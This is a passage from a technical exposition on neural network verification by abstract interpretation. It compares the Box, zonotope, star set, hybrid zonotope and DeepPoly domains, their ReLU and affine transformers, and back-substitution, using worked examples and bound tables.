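Neighbouring affine layers are easy to merge, since we only have to multiply two matrices. Merging across an unstable ReLU is much harder because the merged operation is no longer affine. If the merged block contains enough unstable ReLUs, finding the tightest box around its outputs becomes the NP-hard problem of exactly bounding a whole network.

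Training can reduce the loss of precision instead. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the radius of the smallest possible output box divided by the radius of the box computed layer by layer. For a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons and random weights, the ratio of the expected radii is about 0.056, so Box intervals are typically about 18 times too wide. They also trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with perturbations of at most 2/255, and estimated tightness from very small boxes around the inputs. Adversarial training, which uses the most damaging inputs an attack can find, gave a tightness of 0.001. Training on the Box bounds gave 0.803, but accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 81.2% to 63.0%.

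Box can be nearly useless on one network and nearly optimal on another with the same architecture. This helps explain why such a crude domain is still popular for training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for training provably robust networks.

### The absolute value function

A very small network shows the same loss without any perturbation analysis around it. For every x,

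|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Let x range over [−1, 1]. The first layer computes x and −x, and Box gives each the interval [−1, 1]. ReLU turns both intervals into [0, 1], so Box gives their sum the interval [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

The pairs (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) form an L made up of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and to (0, 1). The smallest box around it is the unit square, so the analysis is still optimal up to this point. Over this square, the sum is largest at the corner (1, 1), which would need x to be both 1 and −1. Changing the sign of one weight gives the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for which Box finds the true range because the extreme values lie at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network produces both.

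For a general interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, Box returns [0, u − l], while the true range is [0, max(u, −l)]. Box's upper bound is at most twice the true one, and exactly twice when the interval is symmetric. Splitting the interval at zero removes the error, because on each half one of the two ReLUs always returns 0.

A different formula may do worse. Writing |x| as 2·ReLU(x) − x, with a connection that carries x past the ReLU, gives [0, 2] − [−1, 1] = [−1, 3]. A transformer that treats the absolute value as one operation returns [0, 1] immediately. (Rewriting the ReLU network cannot fully solve the problem: Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, cite a proof that no ReLU network for |x| gives the true range on every interval.)

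### Other activations and products

The ReLU rule extends to every increasing activation σ, such as sigmoid or tanh, by mapping [l, u] to [σ(l), σ(u)]. If σ is continuous, it takes every value between σ(l) and σ(u), so the rule is exact in the map reading. The rule is not exact for a step function that jumps from 0 to 1. On [−1, 1] this function produces only the values 0 and 1, but the best interval, [0, 1], also contains everything between them.

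If a continuous activation both rises and falls, its extreme values may lie inside the interval [l, u]. GELU, for example, has its minimum near −0.75. The best rule takes the minimum and maximum over the whole interval, and it is also exact. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool with a Box domain, notes that interval arithmetic can also handle functions such as sine and cosine.

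Composing the best Box transformers for an affine layer and a continuous non-monotone activation still gives the best Box transformer for the two together. Non-monotone functions are not backward-complete, because completeness can fail on sets with gaps, such as the odd integers. But over an input box, the values of a neuron in a continuous network have no gaps, so the smallest interval enclosing them contains no other values.

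Some architectures also multiply neurons together, for example in the attention layers of language models. The Box rule for a product computes the four products of endpoints and takes the smallest and largest as bounds. Checking the endpoints is enough because xy is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. The *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants* notes that this rule is exact over the real numbers. That holds only if the two factors vary independently. Multiplying [−1, 1] by itself gives [−1, 1], but the square of a number in [−1, 1] lies in [0, 1].

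In their lecture notes, Goubault and Putot, in *Set-based computation and abstract interpretation*, write the same function in three ways and evaluate each for x in [−2, 1]:

| Formula | Box result |
|---|---|
| x(x + 1) | [−4, 2] |
| x² + x | [−2, 5] |
| (x + ½)² − ¼ | [−¼, 2] |

All three results are sound, but only the last equals the true range. Its formula contains x only once, so no step combines two quantities that depend on each other.

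For products, the centre-radius form can lose precision that the endpoint form keeps. Xie and Alanwar analyse a product ah, where a is never negative, using a rule that takes the product of the two centres as the new centre. Let a lie in [0, 1] and h in [0, 2]. The endpoint rule gives the true range, [0, 2]. The centre-radius rule puts the centre at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the radius must be 1.5 to reach 2, and the result is [−1, 2]. This is sound but not optimal. Xie and Alanwar show that the excess radius is the radius of a times the smaller of h's radius and the absolute value of h's centre, here 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both factors are small for small boxes, so the loss is slight.

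## The zonotope domain

Box loses precision in the last layer of the example network because a box cannot represent that x₅ and x₆ depend on the same inputs. A zonotope represents this dependence through shared noise symbols. However, unlike Box, the zonotope domain has neither an exact nor a best transformer for a ReLU layer.

### Affine layers

Write the neurons before a layer as x = c + Gε, where c is the vector of centres, ε is the vector of noise symbols and G is the matrix of their coefficients. An affine layer then gives

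Wx + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

Applying the affine map Wx + b to a zonotope gives another zonotope, with a new centre and coefficients but the same noise symbols ε. Each choice of ε gives a point x of the old zonotope and the matching output Wx + b, so the transformer neither adds nor misses any points and is exact in the map reading. In the assignment reading, we keep the old affine expressions alongside the new ones. Each choice of ε gives a pair (x, Wx + b), so the transformer is also exact in this reading. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* proves the same result for affine assignments in programs.

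In the example network, the inputs are x₁ = 0.3 + 0.3ε₁ and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.3ε₂, and the first layer gives

- x₃ = 0.7 + 0.3ε₁ + 0.3ε₂
- x₄ = −0.1 + 0.3ε₁ − 0.3ε₂

These two expressions describe the tilted square exactly. (The monograph prints the last coefficient of x₃ as 0.4, which is a slip.)

Two consecutive affine layers give the coefficients W₂W₁G, so contributions of opposite sign cancel. Box gets this cancellation only if we first merge the layers by hand. With zonotopes, the network that subtracts one copy of x from another gives exactly 0. The rotating recurrent update, whose Box bounds grow without limit, also causes no wrapping effect, although each step adds two noise symbols for the new inputs.

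The amount of computation depends on the number of noise symbols, because an affine layer multiplies W by every column of G. With p symbols, this takes about p + 1 times as much work as running the layer once. The analysis starts with one symbol per input and adds more at the ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes merging symbols when there are too many, which keeps the analysis sound but loses some precision. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, need such merging for networks that apply the same layer until the values settle. They choose as many new directions as there are neurons, write every old column of G in terms of those directions, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients for each direction.

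### Bands around an unstable ReLU

The affine expression of a neuron x directly gives its exact range [l, u] over the zonotope. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU output y gets the same expression as x. If u ≤ 0, y gets the constant 0. These two rules are exact in both senses and need no new noise symbol.

Now suppose l < 0 < u. We can let y follow x with some slope s and use a new noise symbol to cover the error y − sx. For x ≤ 0 the error is −sx, and for x ≥ 0 it is (1 − s)x. If s lies between 0 and 1, neither expression is ever negative, and each is largest at the end of the interval. The error therefore ranges from 0 to

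h = max(−sl, (1 − s)u),

and y lies in the band

sx ≤ y ≤ sx + h.

The new affine expression is y = sx + h/2 + (h/2)ε_new, with x replaced by its old expression. Slopes below 0 or above 1 also give sound bands, but these are taller than the bands for s = 0 and s = 1, respectively.

We can treat all neurons of a layer this way at once. Any point of the old zonotope comes from some choice of the old symbols. That choice fixes every x in the layer, and each new symbol can then take the value that gives its own y the correct value. This works because every neuron keeps its old expression.

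### The band of least area

In the (x, y) plane, the band is a parallelogram with two vertical sides, and its area is h(u − l). As s grows, −sl rises and (1 − s)u falls, so h is smallest where the two are equal:

s = u/(u − l),  h = −lu/(u − l).

The area is then −lu. DeepZ, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built in 2018, uses this transformer. They proved that the transformer has the smallest area among those that change only the expression for y.

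No sound zonotope can have a smaller area in this plane. A sound zonotope is convex and contains the graph of the ReLU, so it contains the triangle with corners A = (l, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (u, u), whose area is −lu/2. It also contains the reflections A′, B′ and C′ of these corners through its centre o.

- If o is not inside the triangle, some line through o has the triangle on one side and its reflection on the other. The zonotope contains both, so its area is at least −lu.
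- If o is inside the triangle, the zonotope contains the hexagon AC′BA′CB′, which consists of six triangles that meet at o. The triangle oAC′ has the same area as oAC, because C and C′ are equally far from the line through o and A. The same holds for the other five, so together they cover twice the area of ABC, which is again −lu.

Singh and colleagues mention that one could minimise the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but this is too expensive, and it would no longer be possible to handle each neuron separately. (Whether a small area is the right aim at all is a question for the choice between transformers.)

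### Why no ReLU transformer is best

Three of the bands are enough to show that no best transformer exists in the assignment reading:

| Slope | Band |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ≤ y ≤ u |
| 1 | x ≤ y ≤ x − l |
| u/(u − l) | ux/(u − l) ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) |

A best transformer's output would have to lie inside all three. For x in [l, u], the strongest lower bounds are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and the strongest upper bound is the one from the last row. Together they define the triangle ABC, also known as the triangle relaxation. Any zonotope that contains the graph of the ReLU must contain this triangle, so the best output would have to equal it. No best transformer exists, because every zonotope has a centre of symmetry and a triangle does not.

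This proves the premise missing from the general argument from intersections, that no zonotope fits between the true results and the intersection of the sound outputs. The proof also covers networks with more neurons. We project the supposed best output onto the (x, y) plane, and because the projection of a zonotope is a zonotope, the same contradiction follows.

In the map reading, a single neuron has an exact transformer, which takes [l, u] to [0, u]. A layer with two neurons, however, can lack a best transformer. Suppose the layer contains x and z = x − l, which is never negative. ReLU leaves z unchanged, so the output pairs (z, y) form the same bent line as before, shifted sideways by −l. The three bands shift with it, so again no best transformer exists.

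### A smaller zonotope can be worse

The parallelogram with corners (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, u) and (u + l, u) also contains the triangle, and its area is also −lu. It even has an advantage over the DeepZ band, since y never becomes negative in it. As a zonotope, it is

x = (l + u)/2 − (l/2)a + (u/2)b,  y = u/2 + (u/2)b,

with two new noise symbols a and b.

The new expression for x uses new noise symbols, while the neurons that shared its old symbols still use those. No affine relation between the old and new symbols holds for every input, so the analysis has to let them vary independently and loses every link between y and the other neurons. In the example network, this parallelogram gives x₆ = 0.25 + 0.25b, which is the interval [0, 0.5] again.

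*A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* has a more drastic example. A program takes an input x in [−1, 1] and returns y = x + 1 if x ≥ 0 and y = x − 1 otherwise. One zonotope for the pairs (x, y) is x = ε₁, y = ε₁ + η₁, with area 4. A second zonotope, with area 2, fits inside the first but describes x and y with two fresh symbols instead of ε₁. If the calling program then subtracts its own input ε₁ from y, the larger zonotope gives η₁, which lies in [−1, 1], while the smaller one gives the wider range [−3, 3].

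The paper therefore orders zonotopes by a stricter relation than inclusion, in which each input symbol stands for the same input in both zonotopes. For example, 1 + ε₁ ranges over [0, 2] and 1 + 2ε₁ over [−1, 3]. The first interval lies inside the second, but the two expressions assign different values to the same input, so neither is below the other. The expression 1 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.5η is above both, because it averages their coefficients and covers the difference with a new symbol, η. It is a minimal upper bound, but in general a least upper bound does not exist.

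### The example network

Only one ReLU in the example network is unstable. Its input x₄ has the range [−0.7, 0.5], so the DeepZ slope is 5/12 and the height of the band is 3.5/12. This gives

x₆ = (1.25 + 1.5ε₁ − 1.5ε₂ + 1.75ε₃)/12,

while x₅ keeps the expression for x₃. The last layer then gives

- o₀ = (15.65 + 5.1ε₁ + 2.1ε₂ + 1.75ε₃)/12
- o₁ = (3.55 + 5.7ε₁ + 8.7ε₂ − 1.75ε₃)/12
- o₀ − o₁ = (12.1 − 0.6ε₁ − 6.6ε₂ + 3.5ε₃)/12

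| | True range | Box | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₀ | [0.6, 1.8] | [0.6, 2.3] | [0.56, 2.05] |
| o₁ | [−0.8, 1.6] | [−1.3, 1.6] | [−1.05, 1.64] |
| o₀ − o₁ | [0.2, 1.8] | [0.2, 2.4] | [0.117, 1.9] |

The Box bounds for the difference were computed with the last layer merged. The zonotope analysis proves the property without this merging, since its lower bound for the difference, 0.117, is positive.

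Three of the six zonotope bounds are worse than the Box bounds, even though every box is a zonotope, because the zonotope approximation allows negative ReLU outputs. For example, the true minimum of o₀ is 0.6, at the input (0, 0.1), where x₄ = −0.1 and x₆ = 0. The lower edge of the band allows x₆ = (5/12)(−0.1) ≈ −0.04 there, so the bound drops to 0.56. Over the whole zonotope, x₆ can go down to −0.29, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. The other three bounds are better than the Box bounds because ε₁ and ε₂ partly cancel.

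A richer domain therefore does not guarantee better bounds when the transformer is not best. The band with slope 0 would have given the difference a lower bound of 0.2, which is its true minimum, but an upper bound of 2.4, the same as Box. To address this, PyRAT runs Box alongside the zonotope analysis and intersects the bounds. Here the intersection would give [0.6, 2.05] for o₀, [−1.05, 1.6] for o₁ and, with the last layer merged, [0.2, 1.9] for the difference.

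### The absolute value function

Box gives the range [0, 2] for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1]. For zonotopes, let x = ε₁. Both ReLUs are unstable, with slope 1/2 and height 1/2:

- ReLU(x) becomes 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
- ReLU(−x) becomes 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃

In the sum, ε₁ cancels and leaves 0.5 + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, which ranges over [0, 1]. These bounds are exact, even though the zonotope approximation of each ReLU ranges over [−0.5, 1]. Without ε₁, however, the expression no longer relates |x| to x.

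On an interval [l, u] that contains zero, the zonotope upper bound is always exact, but the lower bound is exact only when l = −u and is negative otherwise. On [−1, 3], for instance, zonotopes give [−0.5, 3] and Box gives [0, 4].

Box is more precise on ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where it computes the true range, [−1, 1]. The zonotope analysis gives ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.25ε₃, which ranges over [−1.5, 1.5]. The two networks have the same hidden neurons and differ only in one output weight, so the ReLU layer alone doesn't determine which domain will be more precise.

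### From AI2 to DeepZ

For an unstable ReLU, the zonotope analysis of Gehr and colleagues in *AI2* cut the zonotope at x = 0, set x to zero in the negative part, and joined the two parts by enclosing them in a single zonotope. Neither the cut nor the join has a best result in this domain. *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008) shows that one such join is not associative. Joining three affine expressions in different orders can give different results, and the result may not be a minimal upper bound of the three. An analysis that handles a layer's many unstable ReLUs one by one may therefore depend on their order.

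DeepZ replaced the cases with the single formula above, which requires computation proportional to the number of noise symbols for each neuron. Singh and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. For the first 100 test images of each, they gave the verifier up to ten minutes per image to prove that no change of at most ε per pixel alters the predicted class. On a small network with 610 hidden neurons, AI2 was slower than DeepZ and proved fewer properties. Another verifier, Fast-Lin, was as precise as DeepZ but up to 2.5 times slower, and its bounds did not account for floating-point rounding.

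The results for the large networks were:

| Data | Hidden neurons | ε | Properties proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The time grows with ε because a larger input box makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol. All of these networks were trained with DiffAI, which uses bounds from abstract interpretation, so the high percentages do not apply to networks with ordinary training.

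The approach is still in use eight years later. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also adds one noise symbol per unstable ReLU. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) combines the exact affine transformer with the standard ReLU enclosure to study networks with low-precision weights.

#### Sigmoid

DeepZ also has a band for sigmoid. Its slope is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u, which keeps the range of y at exactly [σ(l), σ(u)]. Among the bands with this range, it has the least area. PyRAT instead uses the slope of the line from (l, σ(l)) to (u, σ(u)), which does not preserve this range. On [−2, 2], this reduces the band's height from 0.34 to 0.08 but widens the range of y from [0.12, 0.88] to [0.08, 0.92]. (The formula in the PyRAT paper gives only half the necessary height on this interval, presumably because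 of a misprint.) Unlike ReLU, sigmoid is never affine on an interval of positive width, so every sigmoid neuron with such an input range adds a noise symbol.

### Star sets

The triangle relaxation is not a zonotope, but we can obtain it from one by restricting the noise symbols. A star set consists of affine expressions, as in a zonotope, together with linear inequalities that the symbols have to satisfy. For the unstable ReLU of the example, Singh and colleagues write x₆ = ε₃ in their monograph and require

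ε₃ ≥ 0,  ε₃ ≥ x₄,  ε₃ ≤ (5x₄ + 3.5)/12.

Affine layers remain exact because they change only the expressions, not the inequalities. However, computing a neuron's range now requires solving two linear programs instead of evaluating a simple sum.

The range of o₀ − o₁ over the star set is [0.2, 1.9], so an analysis with star sets can prove that the difference is at least 0.15, where the zonotope analysis returns "unknown". The lower bound is exact, but the true maximum is 1.8. A star set could represent the convex hull of the ReLU layer's true result, which would make the upper bound exact too. The usual transformer does not compute this hull because it uses only the interval for x₄ and ignores which inputs produce which value of x₄.

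PyRAT's constrained zonotopes reach the same lower bound without a linear-programming solver. They keep the DeepZ band and add the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. To bound an expression from below, PyRAT subtracts a non-negative multiple λ of a constrained quantity and takes the ordinary zonotope bound of what is left. In the example, x₆ ≥ 0, so

o₀ − o₁ ≥ (o₀ − o₁) − λx₆ for every λ ≥ 0.

With λ = 0, the right side has the old lower bound, 0.117. With λ = 2, it becomes 0.8 − 0.3ε₁ − 0.3ε₂, whose minimum is 0.2. Every choice of λ gives a sound bound, so PyRAT can search for a good λ by gradient ascent and stop at any time.

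The idea of restricting the symbols predates its use on networks. In the program that Ghorbal and colleagues analyse, x = 5 + 5ε₁ ranges over [0, 10], and one branch requires 32.5 + 45ε₁ + 12.5ε₂ ≤ 0. This forces ε₁ to be at most −0.44, so x is at most 2.8 in that branch.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Star sets are convex, so they cannot represent the bent graph of a ReLU exactly. Hybrid zonotopes can represent it exactly because they also allow binary noise symbols, which take only the values −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope with n binary symbols is a union of up to 2ⁿ convex pieces, but describing it takes only n extra columns and some linear equations.

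*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci et al., 2023) builds the graph of a ReLU on [−a, a] from three copies of one parallelogram. The first is the parallelogram of area −lu from above, with l = −a and u = a. Shifting it by (−a, −a) gives a second copy, which meets the first only in the flat part of the graph, the segment from (−a, 0) to (0, 0). Shifting the first by (a, 0) gives a third copy, which meets the first only in the rising part, the segment from (0, 0) to (a, a). A binary symbol selects one of the two shifted copies to intersect with the first, and its two values together give exactly the graph.

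Each ReLU requires four continuous symbols, one binary symbol and three equations, one of which connects it to the previous layer. The description of a whole network therefore grows linearly with the number of neurons, and it can be reused for every input set within the chosen bounds.

Both kinds of layer now have exact transformers, so the final element represents exactly the set of true outputs. For the example network, the range of o₀ − o₁ is [0.2, 1.8], so the analysis can prove that the difference stays below 1.85, which neither zonotopes nor star sets with the triangle can do. Extracting this range from the final element is hard because it requires mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver may have to try exponentially many combinations of the binary symbols. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* reports that, for this reason, the method works only for small networks so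 far. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the same exact representation during training.

The name "hybrid zonotope" is ambiguous. Müller and colleagues use it for an ordinary zonotope plus a box, in which each neuron has its own additional noise symbol. That domain has no binary symbols and is convex, so it has no exact transformer for an unstable ReLU.

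## The DeepPoly domain

The zonotope band around an unstable ReLU has two parallel edges, so it allows negative outputs that no ReLU produces. DeepPoly bounds each neuron by two linear expressions whose slopes may differ. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) classifies verifiers by whether the two slopes must be equal. Fast-Lin and DeepZ use equal slopes, while CROWN and DeepPoly allow them to differ.

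### Affine layers

For an affine neuron xᵢ := v + Σ wⱼxⱼ, DeepPoly stores v + Σ wⱼxⱼ as both the lower and the upper bound. A point satisfies the new bounds exactly when its old coordinates satisfy the old bounds and xᵢ equals this expression. The assignment produces these points and no others, so the transformer is exact. In the example network, the first layer gives x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂.

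This works only in the assignment reading, because the bounds refer to x₁ and x₂. In the map reading, the analysis would have to describe the tilted square using only x₃ and x₄. The square has two upper edges, x₄ ≤ x₃ − 0.2 and x₄ ≤ 1.2 − x₃, but DeepPoly allows only one upper bound on x₄.

DeepPoly does not even have a best transformer for this affine layer in the map reading, whereas zonotopes are exact for affine layers in both readings. A linear bound that lies below both edges is at most −0.1 at x₃ = 0.1 and at x₃ = 1.3, so it is also at most −0.1 halfway between them, at x₃ = 0.7, where x₄ reaches 0.5. In practice, a DeepPoly verifier has to keep the bounds of all earlier layers in memory. The rest of this section uses the assignment reading.

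In DeepPoly, exactness applies to the linear bounds, not to the interval stored with them. *ConstraintFlow* likewise states that the linear bounds of an affine neuron are exact but that its interval needs a separate calculation.

A loose interval does not reduce precision until the next ReLU. Suppose the analysis stored [−1, 1] for x₄ instead of [−0.7, 0.5]. The element would still represent the same set, because the linear bounds would still give x₄ = x₁ − x₂. But the ReLU rule depends on the interval, so the final upper bound on o₀ would rise from 2.05 to 2.25.

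### ReLU, sigmoid and max pooling

Let x be the input of a ReLU, y its output and [l, u] the stored interval of x. DeepPoly stores y = x if l ≥ 0 and y = 0 if u ≤ 0, and both rules are exact.

For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u):

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

No sound linear bound in x alone can be lower on [l, u], because it has to be at least 0 at x = l and at least u at x = u. For the lower bound there are two natural candidates:

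| Lower bound | Stored interval for y | Area between the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | [0, u] | u(u − l)/2 |
| y ≥ x | [l, u] | −l(u − l)/2 |

DeepPoly picks the one with the smaller area, which is y ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and y ≥ x otherwise. (Every line y ≥ λx with λ between 0 and 1 is also sound, and later verifiers tune λ.) For x₄ the areas are 0.3 and 0.42, so the analysis stores

0 ≤ x₆ ≤ (5x₄ + 3.5)/12.

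Keeping both lower bounds would be more precise, but their number would grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues, who introduced DeepPoly in 2019, point out that a sum of p such neurons would have 2^p lower bounds, one for each combination of the neurons' bounds.

For sigmoid and tanh, DeepPoly stores the exact output range [σ(l), σ(u)]. If the input interval contains zero in its interior, the two linear bounds form the same band as in DeepZ. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the curve is either convex or concave, and DeepPoly replaces one edge of the band with the chord. On [1, 3], this raises the lower bound of sigmoid at x = 3 from 0.82 to the true value, 0.95.

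In max pooling, if one input's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others, the output y equals that input and DeepPoly's rule is exact. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the largest lower bound as the linear lower bound of y. Its upper bound for y is the largest upper bound in the group, a constant that doesn't preserve any relation between y and the inputs.

### Back-substitution

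Back-substitution replaces neurons with their linear bounds until only inputs remain, then substitutes the endpoints of the input intervals. To compute the upper endpoint of a neuron's interval, it uses upper bounds where the coefficient is positive and lower bounds where it is negative. For the lower endpoint, it does the reverse.

For o₀ in the example network, the steps are:

1. The last layer gives o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5.
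2. Since x₅ = x₃ and x₆ ≤ (5x₄ + 3.5)/12, we get o₀ ≤ x₃ + (5/12)x₄ + 9.5/12.
3. Replacing x₃ by x₁ + x₂ and x₄ by x₁ − x₂ gives o₀ ≤ (17x₁ + 7x₂ + 9.5)/12.
4. The right side is largest at x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.7, where it equals 2.05.

Stopping after step 2 and inserting the upper ends of x₃ and x₄ would give 2.3, the same as Box. That calculation uses a large value of x₂ for x₃ and a small one for x₄. In step 3, the two contributions of x₂ partly cancel, which lowers the bound to 2.05.

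For the property itself, one round of substitution turns the difference o₀ − o₁ into 1.5 − x₅ + 2x₆, so nobody has to merge the last layer by hand. The lower bound needs the upper bound of x₅, which is x₃, and the lower bound of x₆, which is 0:

o₀ − o₁ ≥ 1.5 − x₃ = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.2.

This proves the property, and 0.2 is the true minimum.

| | True range | Box | Zonotope | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
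| o₀ | [0.6, 1.8] | [0.6, 2.3] | [0.56, 2.05] | [0.6, 2.05] |
| o₁ | [−0.8, 1.6] | [−1.3, 1.6] | [−1.05, 1.64] | [−1.05, 1.6] |
| o₀ − o₁ | [0.2, 1.8] | [0.2, 2.4] | [0.117, 1.9] | [0.2, 1.9] |

The Box range for the difference again assumes a merged last layer. On this network, DeepPoly matches the better of Box and zonotope on every bound. This depends on using x₆ ≥ 0 as the lower bound for x₆. With x₆ ≥ x₄ instead, the difference would have the lower bound 1.5 + x₁ − 3x₂, which falls to −0.6 at (0, 0.7), and the verdict would be "unknown".

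The input set does not have to be a box, because the last step only maximises a linear function over it. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the formula for all inputs within distance ε of a point x₀. If the final expression is a·x + b, its maximum is

a·x₀ + b + ε‖a‖,

where ‖a‖ is the ordinary length of a for Euclidean distance, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries when each coordinate may change by up to ε.

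#### The cost of back-substitution

A verifier runs back-substitution for every neuron that feeds a non-linear operation and for the output differences. Each run takes time proportional to n²L for a network of L layers with at most n neurons each, because every step multiplies a list of coefficients by a weight matrix. Running it for all nL neurons takes time proportional to n³L², so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the work.

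Back-substitution needs much more computation and memory than backpropagation, the backward pass in training, to which it is sometimes compared. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) explains that backpropagation usually starts only from the last layer, whereas back-substitution starts from every layer, and an intermediate convolutional layer can have orders of magnitude more neurons than the output. Stopping back-substitution early and inserting the stored intervals saves time but loses some precision.

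### Back-substitution and linear programming

The linear bounds define a region, and a linear-programming solver can find the tightest interval for a neuron over that region by minimizing and maximizing the neuron's value. Singh and colleagues say in their monograph that back-substitution gives bounds of similar quality in less time, and the *ConstraintFlow* paper calls it an approximate solution of the linear program.

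In real arithmetic, full back-substitution gives the same maximum for a linear expression in x₁, …, xₙ as the linear program over DeepPoly's own linear bounds.

1. No other neuron's bounds mention xₙ, since bounds refer only to earlier neurons.
2. For fixed values of the earlier neurons, the best value of xₙ is therefore its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative.
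3. Replacing xₙ by that bound leaves a problem with one neuron fewer and the same maximum. Repeating this removes all neurons except the inputs.

Step 3 requires the lower bound of xₙ to be at most its upper bound wherever the earlier neurons satisfy their own bounds. Otherwise, some values of the earlier neurons would leave no possible value for xₙ, and back-substitution would not exclude those values. DeepPoly meets this requirement because the chord and the lower bound of an unstable ReLU cross only at the ends of [l, u] or outside it, and every point of the element has x in [l, u]. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same elimination for any analysis with one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron.

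A linear program can compute tighter bounds than back-substitution if it contains more constraints, for example both lower bounds of each ReLU. Back-substitution cannot use both lower bounds at once because it replaces a neuron with a single expression.

Linear programming can also supply tighter intervals for a second DeepPoly run. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) for inputs in [−1, 1]². The property to verify is y₂ > y₁. It holds because the minimum of y₂ − y₁ is 0.5, but DeepPoly's lower bound is −0.5, which is too loose to prove it.

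Yang and colleagues then add the constraint y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0, which describes a violation, and use a solver to compute the range of each neuron. Any violation requires x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ −2/3. These limits shrink the range of the first ReLU's input from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1]. With the new ranges, DeepPoly gives a lower bound of 0.25, so this part of the square contains no violation either, and the property holds.

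Another approach is to reduce the error of back-substitution itself. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) adds such a technique to α-CROWN, a version of CROWN with tuned lower slopes. With this addition, α-CROWN could prove or refute 2,378 properties in the paper's benchmarks, up from 1,087.

### The absolute value function

For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the input to each ReLU ranges over [−1, 1]. The two candidate relaxations therefore have equal area, and in this case DeepPoly uses the lower bound y ≥ 0. The upper bounds (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2 add up to 1, so the result is [0, 1], the true range. DeepPoly also finds the true range of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), [−1, 1], whereas the zonotope analysis gives [−1.5, 1.5].

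It does worse on [−1, 3]. The positive part of the first ReLU's input is now longer, so the area rule selects y ≥ x:

- x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (3x + 3)/4
- 0 ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ (3 − x)/4

The sum lies between x and (x + 3)/2, which gives [−1, 3], although an absolute value is never negative. The zonotope analysis gives [−0.5, 3] and Box gives [0, 4]. Choosing the lower bound with the smaller area loses precision here, because using y ≥ 0 for both ReLUs would give the true range, [0, 3]. A linear program with both lower bounds would also give the true range.

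### Whether a best ReLU transformer exists

In their monograph, Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly has no best transformer for an unstable ReLU, but also that it can represent the triangle relaxation. These statements conflict for a single ReLU on an input interval. The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph and every DeepPoly element is convex, so if DeepPoly can represent the triangle, the triangle is the best output for this case.

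The conflict comes from two definitions of γ. The definition in the 2019 paper uses only the linear bounds. The monograph lists four constraints per neuron, two linear bounds and two interval bounds, which suggests that a point must satisfy all four.

#### One ReLU on an interval

Suppose first that only the linear bounds count. In the (x, y) plane, a DeepPoly element lies between two vertical lines, above one line and below another, so it has at most two non-vertical edges. The triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) has three, so DeepPoly cannot represent it.

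The element with y ≥ 0 contains the point (u, 0), which violates y ≥ x, and the element with y ≥ x contains (l, l), which violates y ≥ 0, so neither lies inside the other. Their intersection is the triangle. A best output would have to lie inside both elements and contain the convex hull of the graph, so it would have to be the triangle. Under this definition, no best transformer exists even for one ReLU.

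If the interval bounds also count as constraints, the linear bound y ≥ x, the interval bound y ≥ 0 and the chord together give exactly the triangle, which is the best output for this ReLU.

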